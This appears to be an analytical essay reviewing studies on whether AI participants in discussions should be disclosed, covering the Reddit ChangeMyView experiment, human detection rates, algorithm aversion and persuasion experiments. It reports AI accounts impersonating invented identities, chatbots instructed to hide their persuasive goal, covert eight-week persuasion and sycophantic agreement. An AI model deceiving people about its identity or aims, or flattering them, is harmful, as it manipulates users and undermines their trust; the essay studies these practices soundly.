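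People who post on r/ChangeMyView agree to let strangers try to change their minds, but they had done so under rules that excluded undisclosed AI, so their consent did not fully cover what the AI did. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the issue was both the deception and the deliberate breaking of rules on which a community had built its trust. Researchers sometimes have to hide a study's purpose because people who know it behave differently, but they normally still tell participants that they are in a study. The Reddit users did not know that there was one. The participants in *Socially fluent AI*, by contrast, had agreed to take part in research, and the researchers report no adverse reactions.

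The argument from consent is weaker on a forum with no rule about AI, because it is less clear what people have agreed to. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines might require researchers to consult the community. If consulted, these moderators would have refused, which they could do on behalf of four million people even though they couldn't consent for them.

Labeling an AI does less to make it accountable than one might expect. When a person in the group says that the clinic is already losing its night staff, others can ask how she knows and trust her less next time if she was wrong. Alpert and Adams argue that we can ask a human what they want and decide whether to trust them, whereas we don't know why a computer produces a particular statement. Jaidka and Ahmed worry about accounts that simulate the standing of someone with relevant experience but have neither that experience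 nor an institution that answers for what they write.

The objection is that a pseudonymous human may be just as unaccountable, and that "AI" does not name anybody who can answer a question. The aftermath on Reddit supports this. By May 2025 it was public knowledge that the accounts were AI, but the people who had run them were still anonymous, and the university said that those people were responsible. Accountability is therefore mainly a reason to disclose the operator. If an assembly's organisers know the operator's name and can hold the operator responsible for false statements, they have most of the accountability that disclosure is meant to provide, even before members learn which speaker is the AI. Members still need to know enough to complain to the right person.

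The fourth argument is that members of a group of equals should have roughly the same chance to influence one another, and a hidden AI gives its operator more than one member's share. One research team ran 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView. In *Socially fluent AI*, some people had two AI teammates, which looked like a majority but were following the same set of instructions. Invented identities can also distort the influence of people who aren't taking part. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) counts the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated among those it wronged. A reader who believes that the invented Black critic of Black Lives Matter is real gets false evidence about what Black people think, and real Black users have to argue against it.

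An AI with one seat and no vote may make a discussion fairer by raising points on behalf of people who are absent. Voices are never equal even without an AI, because confident people talk more, but members can see who is talking a lot and can interrupt them or discount what they say. They can't do the same with an AI they don't suspect is there. A label would let them do so, but thirty-four labelled accounts would still crowd out other people, so equal voice also requires a limit on how many contributions an operator may make.

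### Whether people can work it out for themselves

All four arguments are much weaker if members can tell for themselves whether Alex is human. Most adults have heard of bots, and someone who wants to know could pay attention to how Alex writes.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this. After a ten-minute text chat in groups of three, 786 people judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or answered "not sure", which made 1,572 judgements in all:

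| Who the teammate was | Judged "AI" | Judged "human" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

People correctly called an AI teammate an AI 31.7% of the time, which is the hit rate. They wrongly called a human an AI 27.6% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. Neither figure means much alone, since somebody who called everyone an AI would have a hit rate of 100%. The researchers therefore combined them in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say "AI":

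d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. For the two rates in this study, z is about −0.477 and −0.594, and the difference, d′, is 0.117. A person who guesses blindly has a d′ of 0, while someone who identifies 69% of AIs and wrongly accuses 31% of humans has a d′ of about 1. The 95% interval for the study's d′ runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have had a very slight ability to tell AIs from humans, or none.

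Participants' suspicions that a teammate was an AI were only slightly more accurate than chance. They gave the verdict "AI" 462 times and were right 217 times, or 47%. Calling teammates AI at random would have been right 44% of the time, because that was the share of AIs among the teammates judged. The other 245 verdicts fell on real people. Verdicts of "human" were hardly more informative. They were right 58% of the time, when 56% of the teammates were human.

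Among 349 people who took a test of AI literacy, scores were not clearly related to how well they could tell AIs from humans. People who suspected that a teammate was an AI cited fast replies, a scripted manner or disagreement. But when the researchers compared all the teammates on a range of features together, slower replies were a sign of an AI. AIs also used fewer small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of", and had a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone.

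Software that used such features picked out the AI in 95.3% of the groups with two humans and one AI, where a random choice would be right a third of the time. The conversations therefore contained clues that people missed. But the researchers had trained the software on other conversations with the same AIs, labelled to show which speaker was the AI. Forum moderators have no labelled conversations for an unknown operator's AI, and an operator who changes the AI's instructions may change the clues. Members cannot count on detection software to replace disclosure, but organisers could use it to check whether operators obey a disclosure rule.

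The participants had no warning that AIs might be present until the researchers asked them to judge who was an AI. People who know from the start might watch more closely, but they might also accuse more humans of being AIs. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Cornell University researcher Sara Gilbert asked whether people on r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

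*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no user ever raised a concern that the comments were AI-generated, and takes this as confirmation that AI comments are hard to detect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the CMV Mod Team announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that a forum rule did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts, so some users may have kept earlier suspicions to themselves. Reddit had also removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams, although the order of events is not entirely clear.

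Asking a participant outright whether it is an AI is better than guessing, but only if the AI's operator lets it answer honestly. The instructions in *Socially fluent AI* would have made asking useless. Failing to detect an AI also doesn't mean that people accepted the risk of being deceived, since attentive people do little better than chance.

### When people find out later

An operator who expects nobody to notice the AI could still be exposed by a leak, an investigation or his own staff. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues compared telling people at once with letting them find out afterwards. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 American adults four health messages on subjects such as strep throat and skin cancer, all attributed to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They randomly assigned participants to see a notice that AI had generated the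 messages, a notice that AI had edited them, a denial that AI was involved, or no mention of AI. A fifth group saw no mention of AI until the end, when they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for messages like these and had decided not to say so.

Disclosure at the start lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.2 SD. It also reduced learning. Long and colleagues describe this as 17% less information retained, but the figure appears to refer to the odds of a correct answer. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, and cutting the odds by 17% would lower that to roughly 76%, a much smaller drop than "17% less" suggests.

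People who found out later rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower (about 0.35 SD) than those who had known from the start, and they also considered it less transparent. The early notice did not clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than saying nothing, so the agency gained little from it beyond avoiding that later loss.

We don't know how much of this applies to a deliberating group. The participants read messages from an institution and could not reply. The messages were real CDC posts that, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI, so the experiment measured reactions to a claim about AI, not to AI writing. Members of a group may have confided in the AI or changed their minds because of its story, so they might feel more betrayed than someone who has read four health notices. Or they might blame the AI's operator and go on trusting the rest of the group, but we can't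 tell which from this experiment.

People also learned several pieces of bad news at once from the late notice, which were that AI was involved, that the agency had chosen to hide it, and that journalists had found out. If an assembly tells its members on the first day that one speaker is an AI, and names the speaker before the vote, the only thing they learn late is which speaker it was. Long and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their half-point loss is not evidence against it. The loss is better evidence about an assembly that says nothing and whose members read about the AI in a newspaper after their recommendations have gone to the council. In that case the distrust would probably extend to the organisers, and the council would have to decide what to do with recommendations that the members might no longer support.

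## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In the experiment by Long and colleagues, people found health messages slightly less credible when they carried a notice that AI had written them, even though the wording was the same. This looks like algorithm aversion, which means giving an input less weight because it comes from a machine, when its quality is the same. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite, giving such an input more weight because it comes from a machine. Experiments have found both, so organisers can't assume that a group will discount whatever a labelled AI contributes.

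The condition about quality separates aversion from reasonable distrust. If a program's cost estimates are wrong twice as often as the town clerk's, people are right to prefer the clerk's. Ignoring a program's first-hand testimony isn't aversion either.

Aversion can be reasonable even for estimates and arguments. When researchers give everyone identical advice under different labels, they know that its quality is the same, but the participants don't. Someone who has seen chatbots invent figures may sensibly be cautious about a figure from an AI, even when that figure is accurate. An experiment can therefore show that a label made people give good advice less weight without showing that they were prejudiced.

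### Weight on advice

In the standard advice-taking experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees somebody else's estimate, and may then revise her own. Researchers measure how far she moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a resident thinks that a second night nurse would cost the clinic $40,000 a year. She then receives advice that the cost would be $60,000, and she changes her estimate to $50,000. She has moved halfway toward the advice, so her weight on advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the advice. To test for algorithm aversion or appreciation, researchers tell a random half of the participants that the advice came from people and the other half that it came from an algorithm, then compare the average weights.

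A comparison with human advice is essential, because people underuse advice from anyone, and a participant who ignores a machine may ignore people too. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, explain that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5, but that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice.

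The measure only works with numbers, and most contributions to a deliberation aren't numbers. Nobody can calculate, for example, the weight Terry's group gave to Alex's question. Researchers who study discussions have to use other measures, such as the arguments people go on to raise or how much their attitudes change.

### Why people abandon a better forecaster but prefer an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of aversion. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the right answer alongside their own forecast, the model's, or both. A control group skipped the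 practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat them. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in forecasts about the students, and 90–97% more when ranking American states by number of departing airline passengers. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group but 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Only one of the four studies that tested the effect of seeing a human's errors found a clear drop in confidence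 in the human.

Logg and colleagues instead tested how people treat identical advice before they know how accurate its source is. They had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the true weight. Because averaging guesses is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully credit the figure to either people or an algorithm. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when they credited an algorithm and 0.30 when they credited people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The resident who started at $40,000 would have ended at $49,000 in the first case and $46,000 in the second.

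People also gave more weight to the algorithm when they predicted the popularity of songs, and even when they predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected aversion. But people can appreciate an algorithm and still give its advice too little weight. In another experiment, some people received advice from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. They should have adopted this advice almost entirely, but gave it a weight of only 0.34.

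These findings are compatible. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it to a human or had no clear preference, and Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been. In a deliberation, members rarely learn whether an argument was correct, but they notice at once when a facilitator's summary gets their own view wrong. If the 2015 result carries over, an AI facilitator that misstates a member's view in front of the group may lose more trust than a human who makes the same mistake.

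People's reactions to an algorithm also depend on the alternative to it. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task and let them choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Experts were less willing to take advice. Seventy American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, and when it came from an algorithm, they made less accurate forecasts than ordinary people who had received the same advice. Members of a deliberating group are often defending a view they already hold, and a few may be experts, so they may listen to an AI less than the people guessing weights did.

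People's preference for AI or humans also depends on the task. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 SD (95% interval 0.17 to 0.37) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual. If either condition failed, they favoured humans by 0.50 SD (0.37 to 0.63). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for identifying skin cancer because they want their own circumstances considered. MIT Sloan adds that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or identifying a painting's period.

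"Aversion" in this analysis is broader than the definition used here, because the studies compared preferences for AI and for humans, and a preference may reflect a real difference in quality. The AI ranged from restaurant robots to forecasting software, so the averages are an uncertain guide to language models. Still, the two conditions suggest why deliberation is a mixed case. It includes impersonal tasks, such as checking what a nurse costs, but a resident who explains why she needs the clinic at night probably wants somebody to understand her situation.

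### Whether people would join a discussion run by AI

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who also ran the experiment with the persuasive chatbot, studied what people expect of a discussion before it starts. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), they surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from a list of twelve, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or choosing a balanced set of participants. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in joining such a session and answered five questions about how good and fair they expected it to be.

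| | Human does the task | AI does the task | Difference in average rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in joining | 47.4% | 40.0% | −0.30 points (−0.34 to −0.26), about 0.15 SD |
| Expects good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% | −0.29 points (−0.32 to −0.26), about 0.22 SD |

The percentages are the shares of ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The average effects are modest, but they vary a lot with people's opinions of AI. For each extra point on a scale of perceived AI risks, the penalty on willingness to join grew by 0.13 points. Other things equal, the penalty would be about 0.56 points for someone two points above the average in perceived risk and 0.04 for someone two points below. It was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or thought that AI could have a personality, a sense of humour or morals. Experience of using AI slightly reduced the penalty on willingness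 to join but made no clear difference to the penalty on expected quality. Attitudes to technology in general made no clear difference to either penalty.

Among the 761 people who had at least once expressed no interest in an AI-facilitated session, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred human interaction. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) suggests that politics may be a difficult setting for AI because people tend to think of machines as cold and calculating. People accept this in technical work, but it conflicts with the authenticity and accountability they expect in political communication.

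People rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking but were especially wary of letting it process information and arguments, for instance by summarising contributions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that researchers see these as the most promising uses of AI in deliberation, which makes this wariness a problem for organisers. One possible reason for it is that whoever writes a summary chooses which points to keep, whereas the right answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who checks it.

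The survey measured expectations, since none of its respondents met an AI facilitator. People who have taken part can be more favourable. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that participants on a Stanford University platform rated discussions with an AI facilitator as highly as those with a human one on several points, including whether the group considered opposing arguments. But those participants had agreed to take part, and the survey was designed to include people who might not. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that their respondents were in the same position as ordinary people deciding whether to accept an invitation, most of whom have never seen AI used this way.

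Still, it is much easier to express interest in an assembly than to give up a weekend for it. Respondents also read about both AI and human facilitators, which may have drawn their attention to the difference, while a real invitation usually describes only one format. The size of the effect on attendance is therefore unknown. Its direction is a concern for any assembly meant to resemble the public, because people who worry about AI would be the most likely to stay away, and an assembly on AI policy particularly needs them.

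An organiser who left the AI out of the invitation would be recruiting people by withholding the fact that would have made them decline. That is harder to defend than leaving a label off one argument during a discussion. Offering some groups with a human facilitator would be more honest and might keep some of these people.

People are sometimes more willing to talk when their partner is an AI, and they dislike AI less when the alternative is arguing with an opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 608 people repeatedly chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with a supporter of the opposing party and spending time thinking about their own death. The typical participant equated the conversation with 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the partner was human, but 5.06 minutes if the partner was a bot. A bot may therefore help an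 organiser prepare nervous members for a discussion, but talking to it doesn't replace hearing what the opponents themselves think.

### Whether a label makes people feel less heard

People who join a discussion usually want to feel heard, that is, understood and taken seriously. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) separately varied who wrote a reply and who the recipient thought had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained humans did, according to USC (2024), the university behind the study. But people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that these effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

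Later research has confirmed the effect of the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about emotional situations in their own lives. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to a human. Ratings fell if people suspected that this human had used AI. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, so an AI label would probably hurt a facilitator who says "that must have been frightening" more than one who says "your main concern is the cost".

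*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that an AI label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability and empathy by a little under 0.3 SD each, but did not affect how easy people found it to understand. Crediting a human and an AI together lowered the ratings by about as much as crediting the AI alone. If groups react the same way, telling them that a facilitator edited an AI's draft may do little to raise their ratings of it.

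Part of this discount is reasonable. "I feel for you" is false if the speaker feels nothing. Members of a deliberating group also want the people who will vote to take account of what they said, which a kind reply alone does not ensure. An AI participant may restate a resident's fear perfectly even though no voter has listened to her. If a label makes her feel less heard, it may have given her a more accurate idea of who was listening. An AI facilitator is different, because it can pass her concern on to the group, and she can check whether it has done so. The studies of labelled replies and advice tested neither situation, since they looked at how individuals reacted to a message rather than at a group making a decision.

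### Joining, rating and using

A label can affect whether people join a discussion, how they rate the AI, and whether they use what it says, and these effects need not go together. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose repeatedly between a human's reply and an AI's, with truthful labels. They chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in three studies. Yet in the second study, AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.21 points in the third study, which used human replies selected for their quality.

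People rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's ratings came from times when someone wanted an AI. This may matter a good deal, because *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that the advantage of AI support depends on choice. The AI in that research also wrote about 57 words per turn, compared with 15 for the human listeners, so people were comparing long replies with short ones.

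Ratings are an equally poor guide to whether people will use an algorithm. In the 2015 forecasting studies, people who had seen the model's mistakes were about as confident in its forecasts as in the human's, but most still bet on the human. In the Zurich discussions, Vuk and colleagues found that having Alex as a moderator made people rate the discussion as less representative, even though Alex's groups raised more arguments. The drop was almost the same with and without the AI label. Someone may dislike a labelled chatbot and still change her mind because of what it wrote.

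Announcing that a facilitator is an AI may raise its ratings by changing who joins. Suppose an assembly announces an AI facilitator in its invitations, and the people who most distrust AI decline. The remaining members will probably rate the facilitator well and use its summaries, and a survey on the last day will show no aversion. To detect it, organisers would have to ask the people who declined, or invite randomly chosen households to a human-facilitated group instead and compare acceptance rates.

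## Disclosing identity and disclosing purpose: effects on persuasion

Experiments since 2024 give little support to the idea that labeling a speaker as an AI protects listeners by making them think harder before they change their minds. Telling listeners what the AI is trying to make them believe has a much larger effect, although whether this is good for them depends on what the AI was going to say.

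### Labels on written messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was "an expert AI model", others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, readers' support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

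About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label had almost no effect on persuasion. Their views moved 0.11 points further than those of people who saw no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label gave most readers new information, since only 31% of the people who saw no label thought the author was an AI, while 39% thought it was human and the rest weren't sure.

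The comparison with the human label is less certain. Readers moved about one point less when the message was labeled as written by an AI than when it was labeled as written by a human expert, but the interval (−2.89 to 0.80) includes zero. Excluding readers who didn't believe their label widened the gap to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older readers reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

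The study's conditions may also have made it easy for the AI to persuade people. Both labels described the writer as an expert, the researchers had chosen topics on which few people hold firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement. The researchers expect that a label would reduce an AI's persuasiveness more if it wrote in a more personal, human-sounding way. This is plausible because readers have to take personal stories on trust.

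### Conversations with a supposed human

An AI has more chances to persuade in a conversation than in a single message, and pretending to be human is also more useful there. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between people told "AI" and people told "expert".

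However, the researchers never said that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

An experiment with a more elaborate pretence found a large difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine debated a COVID conspiracy theory they believed with an AI. Some knew that their partner was an AI. Others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers supplied a backstory, delayed the replies and opened the study to this group only during office hours. Both groups received replies in the same human-like style. Confidence in the theory fell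 by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. It rose slightly in a control group that talked about the fire department.

People found the AI less neutral than the supposed human, and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

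The six-point gap is probably too large. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. Those who remained may have been more trusting, and trusting people may change their minds more easily whoever they are talking to. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average drop for everyone assigned to a supposed human would have been about 8.7 points, which is less than two points above the drop with the AI label. The true difference could be anywhere from about two to six points, or somewhat outside that range.

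Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the one in 2025. Health matters more to people than the Kennedy assassination, so they may pay more attention to who is talking, and people may have become warier of AI in the meantime. If either is right, an AI could gain influence by posing as a person in a discussion such as one about closing the local clinic. However, the experiment tested impersonation, since every supposed human came with an invented occupation. An AI that stays silent about what it is might gain less.

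### What happened when people saw the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared disclosing an AI's identity with disclosing its purpose. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each chatted with a chatbot built on GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. Only the notice shown with the chatbot varied between groups. The middle group in the table saw an AI label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout, in line with the EU rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions.

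| What people saw | Number of people | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label did not reduce persuasion in the raw averages, and an equivalence test ruled out an effect large enough to matter. The largest reduction within the test's interval is about two points, or roughly a sixth of the chatbot's effect. Similar tests found no effect large enough to matter on how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. People had noticed the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it.

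This is good evidence about openly artificial chatbots, but it is very limited evidence about concealment. When asked whom they had been talking to, 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, answered that it was an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that wasn't there. The label therefore gave people little new information. An operator cannot cite this result to show that leaving Alex unlabelled among five citizens would be harmless, because almost nobody in the experiment mistook the chatbot for a person. The experiments with supposed humans are more relevant to that case, but their results conflict.

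Disclosing the purpose cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this through persuasion knowledge, people's awareness that somebody is trying to persuade them and how. The idea comes from Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's work in the 1990s on how consumers cope with persuasion. A shopper who realises that the assistant works on commission hears a compliment about a coat differently, even if the compliment is true. She can't tell from the label "This is an AI" whether the AI is trying to persuade her, because it may be selling something or just answering questions.

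The measurements fit this explanation. People who had seen the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge, about half a standard deviation. They also reported arguing back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. The AI label alone did not raise persuasion knowledge. However, people were asked about arguing back only after their attitudes had been measured, so the study can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift. Someone who resisted the chatbot for another reason might also have remembered arguing with it.

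The instructions included an order to hide the chatbot's goal, and learning of such an order gives people a good reason to distrust a chatbot, whatever its goal is. Because the card disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't separate their effects. If an operator had never given such an order, the notice would be milder and might reduce persuasion by less. In addition, an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade on the 60 policies, so there was more persuasion for the card to remove.

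An operator has little reason to disclose its purpose voluntarily. People who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label had neither effect. If disclosing the purpose is voluntary, the operators with the most to hide will choose the plain AI label, which satisfies the demand for openness without making their messages less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want purpose disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since an operator could otherwise write whatever sounds harmless.

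### Whether a general warning is enough

Even if organisers don't know what an operator has told its AI to do, they may be able to protect members with a warning that doesn't name the AI's purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a chat that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be "prompted" to persuade, and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's political views by 48% (with an interval from 37% to 59%).

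In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the AI would argue for. Their views changed by 3.5 points less than the views of people who got no warning. For people who saw only the general warning, the difference was 3.2 points. With about 400 people per group, the experiment can't rule out some benefit from the extra detail, but it suggests that much of the protection comes from realising that an AI might have an aim. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

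Every AI in these two experiments was trying to persuade, so the warning was always appropriate. Alex, the AI in the Zurich discussions, was instructed only to raise missing points. A general warning might make a group suspicious of Alex too, while a specific notice ("this AI looks for arguments nobody has mentioned and takes no side") might reassure the group. Disclosing purpose could then lower the influence of some AIs and raise that of others, which would be desirable, but these experiments tested only whether it lowers influence.

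Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with an AI that was instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong made them trust it less and consider it less objective. It did not clearly make them less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The data do not rule out a modest effect, of up to about 0.2 SD, on how right people felt.

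People may find it easier to resist an argument than a compliment. Someone who knows that a chatbot wants her to support a housing policy can look for holes in its case. If it tells her that she was right to be upset with her sister, she has no opposing case to attack and doesn't want to find one. The warning was also vaguer than the one quoting the campaign's instructions, because it described only what the AI "may" do. This is a reason to worry about an AI facilitator that praises every speaker's point. A notice might lower members' opinion of the facilitator without making them any less pleased with their own views.

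### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these experiments measured opinions right after a single message or conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

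The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through a persuasive conversation. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence that AI is as persuasive outside research studies as it is in them.

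This doesn't show that hidden purposes are harmless, or that openness makes an AI more persuasive, because the two groups differed in far more than whether the AI concealed its aim. The open conversation was about the policy throughout, whereas a person who mostly wants recipes and help with emails may give a chatbot few chances to bring up economic policy. Isolating the effect of hiding the purpose would require holding the same conversation with and without a notice, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did. Kalla's experiment also doesn't show what happens when an AI passes as a person, because it concealed only the chatbot's purpose, not the fact that it was a chatbot.

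As in the open conversation, the members of an assembly on the clinic have come to talk about the clinic, so an AI with a hidden position doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. The reassuring figure of 0.034 SD comes from a setting in which people controlled the topic, whereas an assembly's members have agreed to give up that control for a weekend or more.

The amount an AI writes also affects how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters in text conversations about British policy. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54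 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

If results from private chats carry over to groups, an organiser could therefore weaken an AI's influence more by limiting how much it writes than by labelling it. The limit would also work whether or not anyone knows that the AI is an AI.

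The effect also weakens over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for public opinion, since people have months to hear other views before an election, but it offers little reassurance for an assembly that votes an hour after its last discussion.

In every experiment so far, each participant read or chatted alone. In a group, another member may know that the AI's figures are wrong and say so before anyone accepts them. But a member may also repeat the AI's argument as her own, and people who hear it from her see neither the label nor the notice of purpose. Experiments on individuals can't show which of these happens more often.

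### When losing influence is a loss

Calling the smaller shift "protection" assumes that people were better off keeping their original opinions, which may not be true. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a leading politician from that party.

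This warning reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34% of those who got no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who were warned. The people who were warned stayed interested in the conversation, and wrote and argued more. The same kind of resistance that helped people against a campaign's chatbot made them hold on to a mistake here, and they couldn't easily tell which situation they were in. Still, nearly three quarters of the correction remained despite a warning designed to provoke partisans, so an honest AI with a plain notice may not lose much of its effect.

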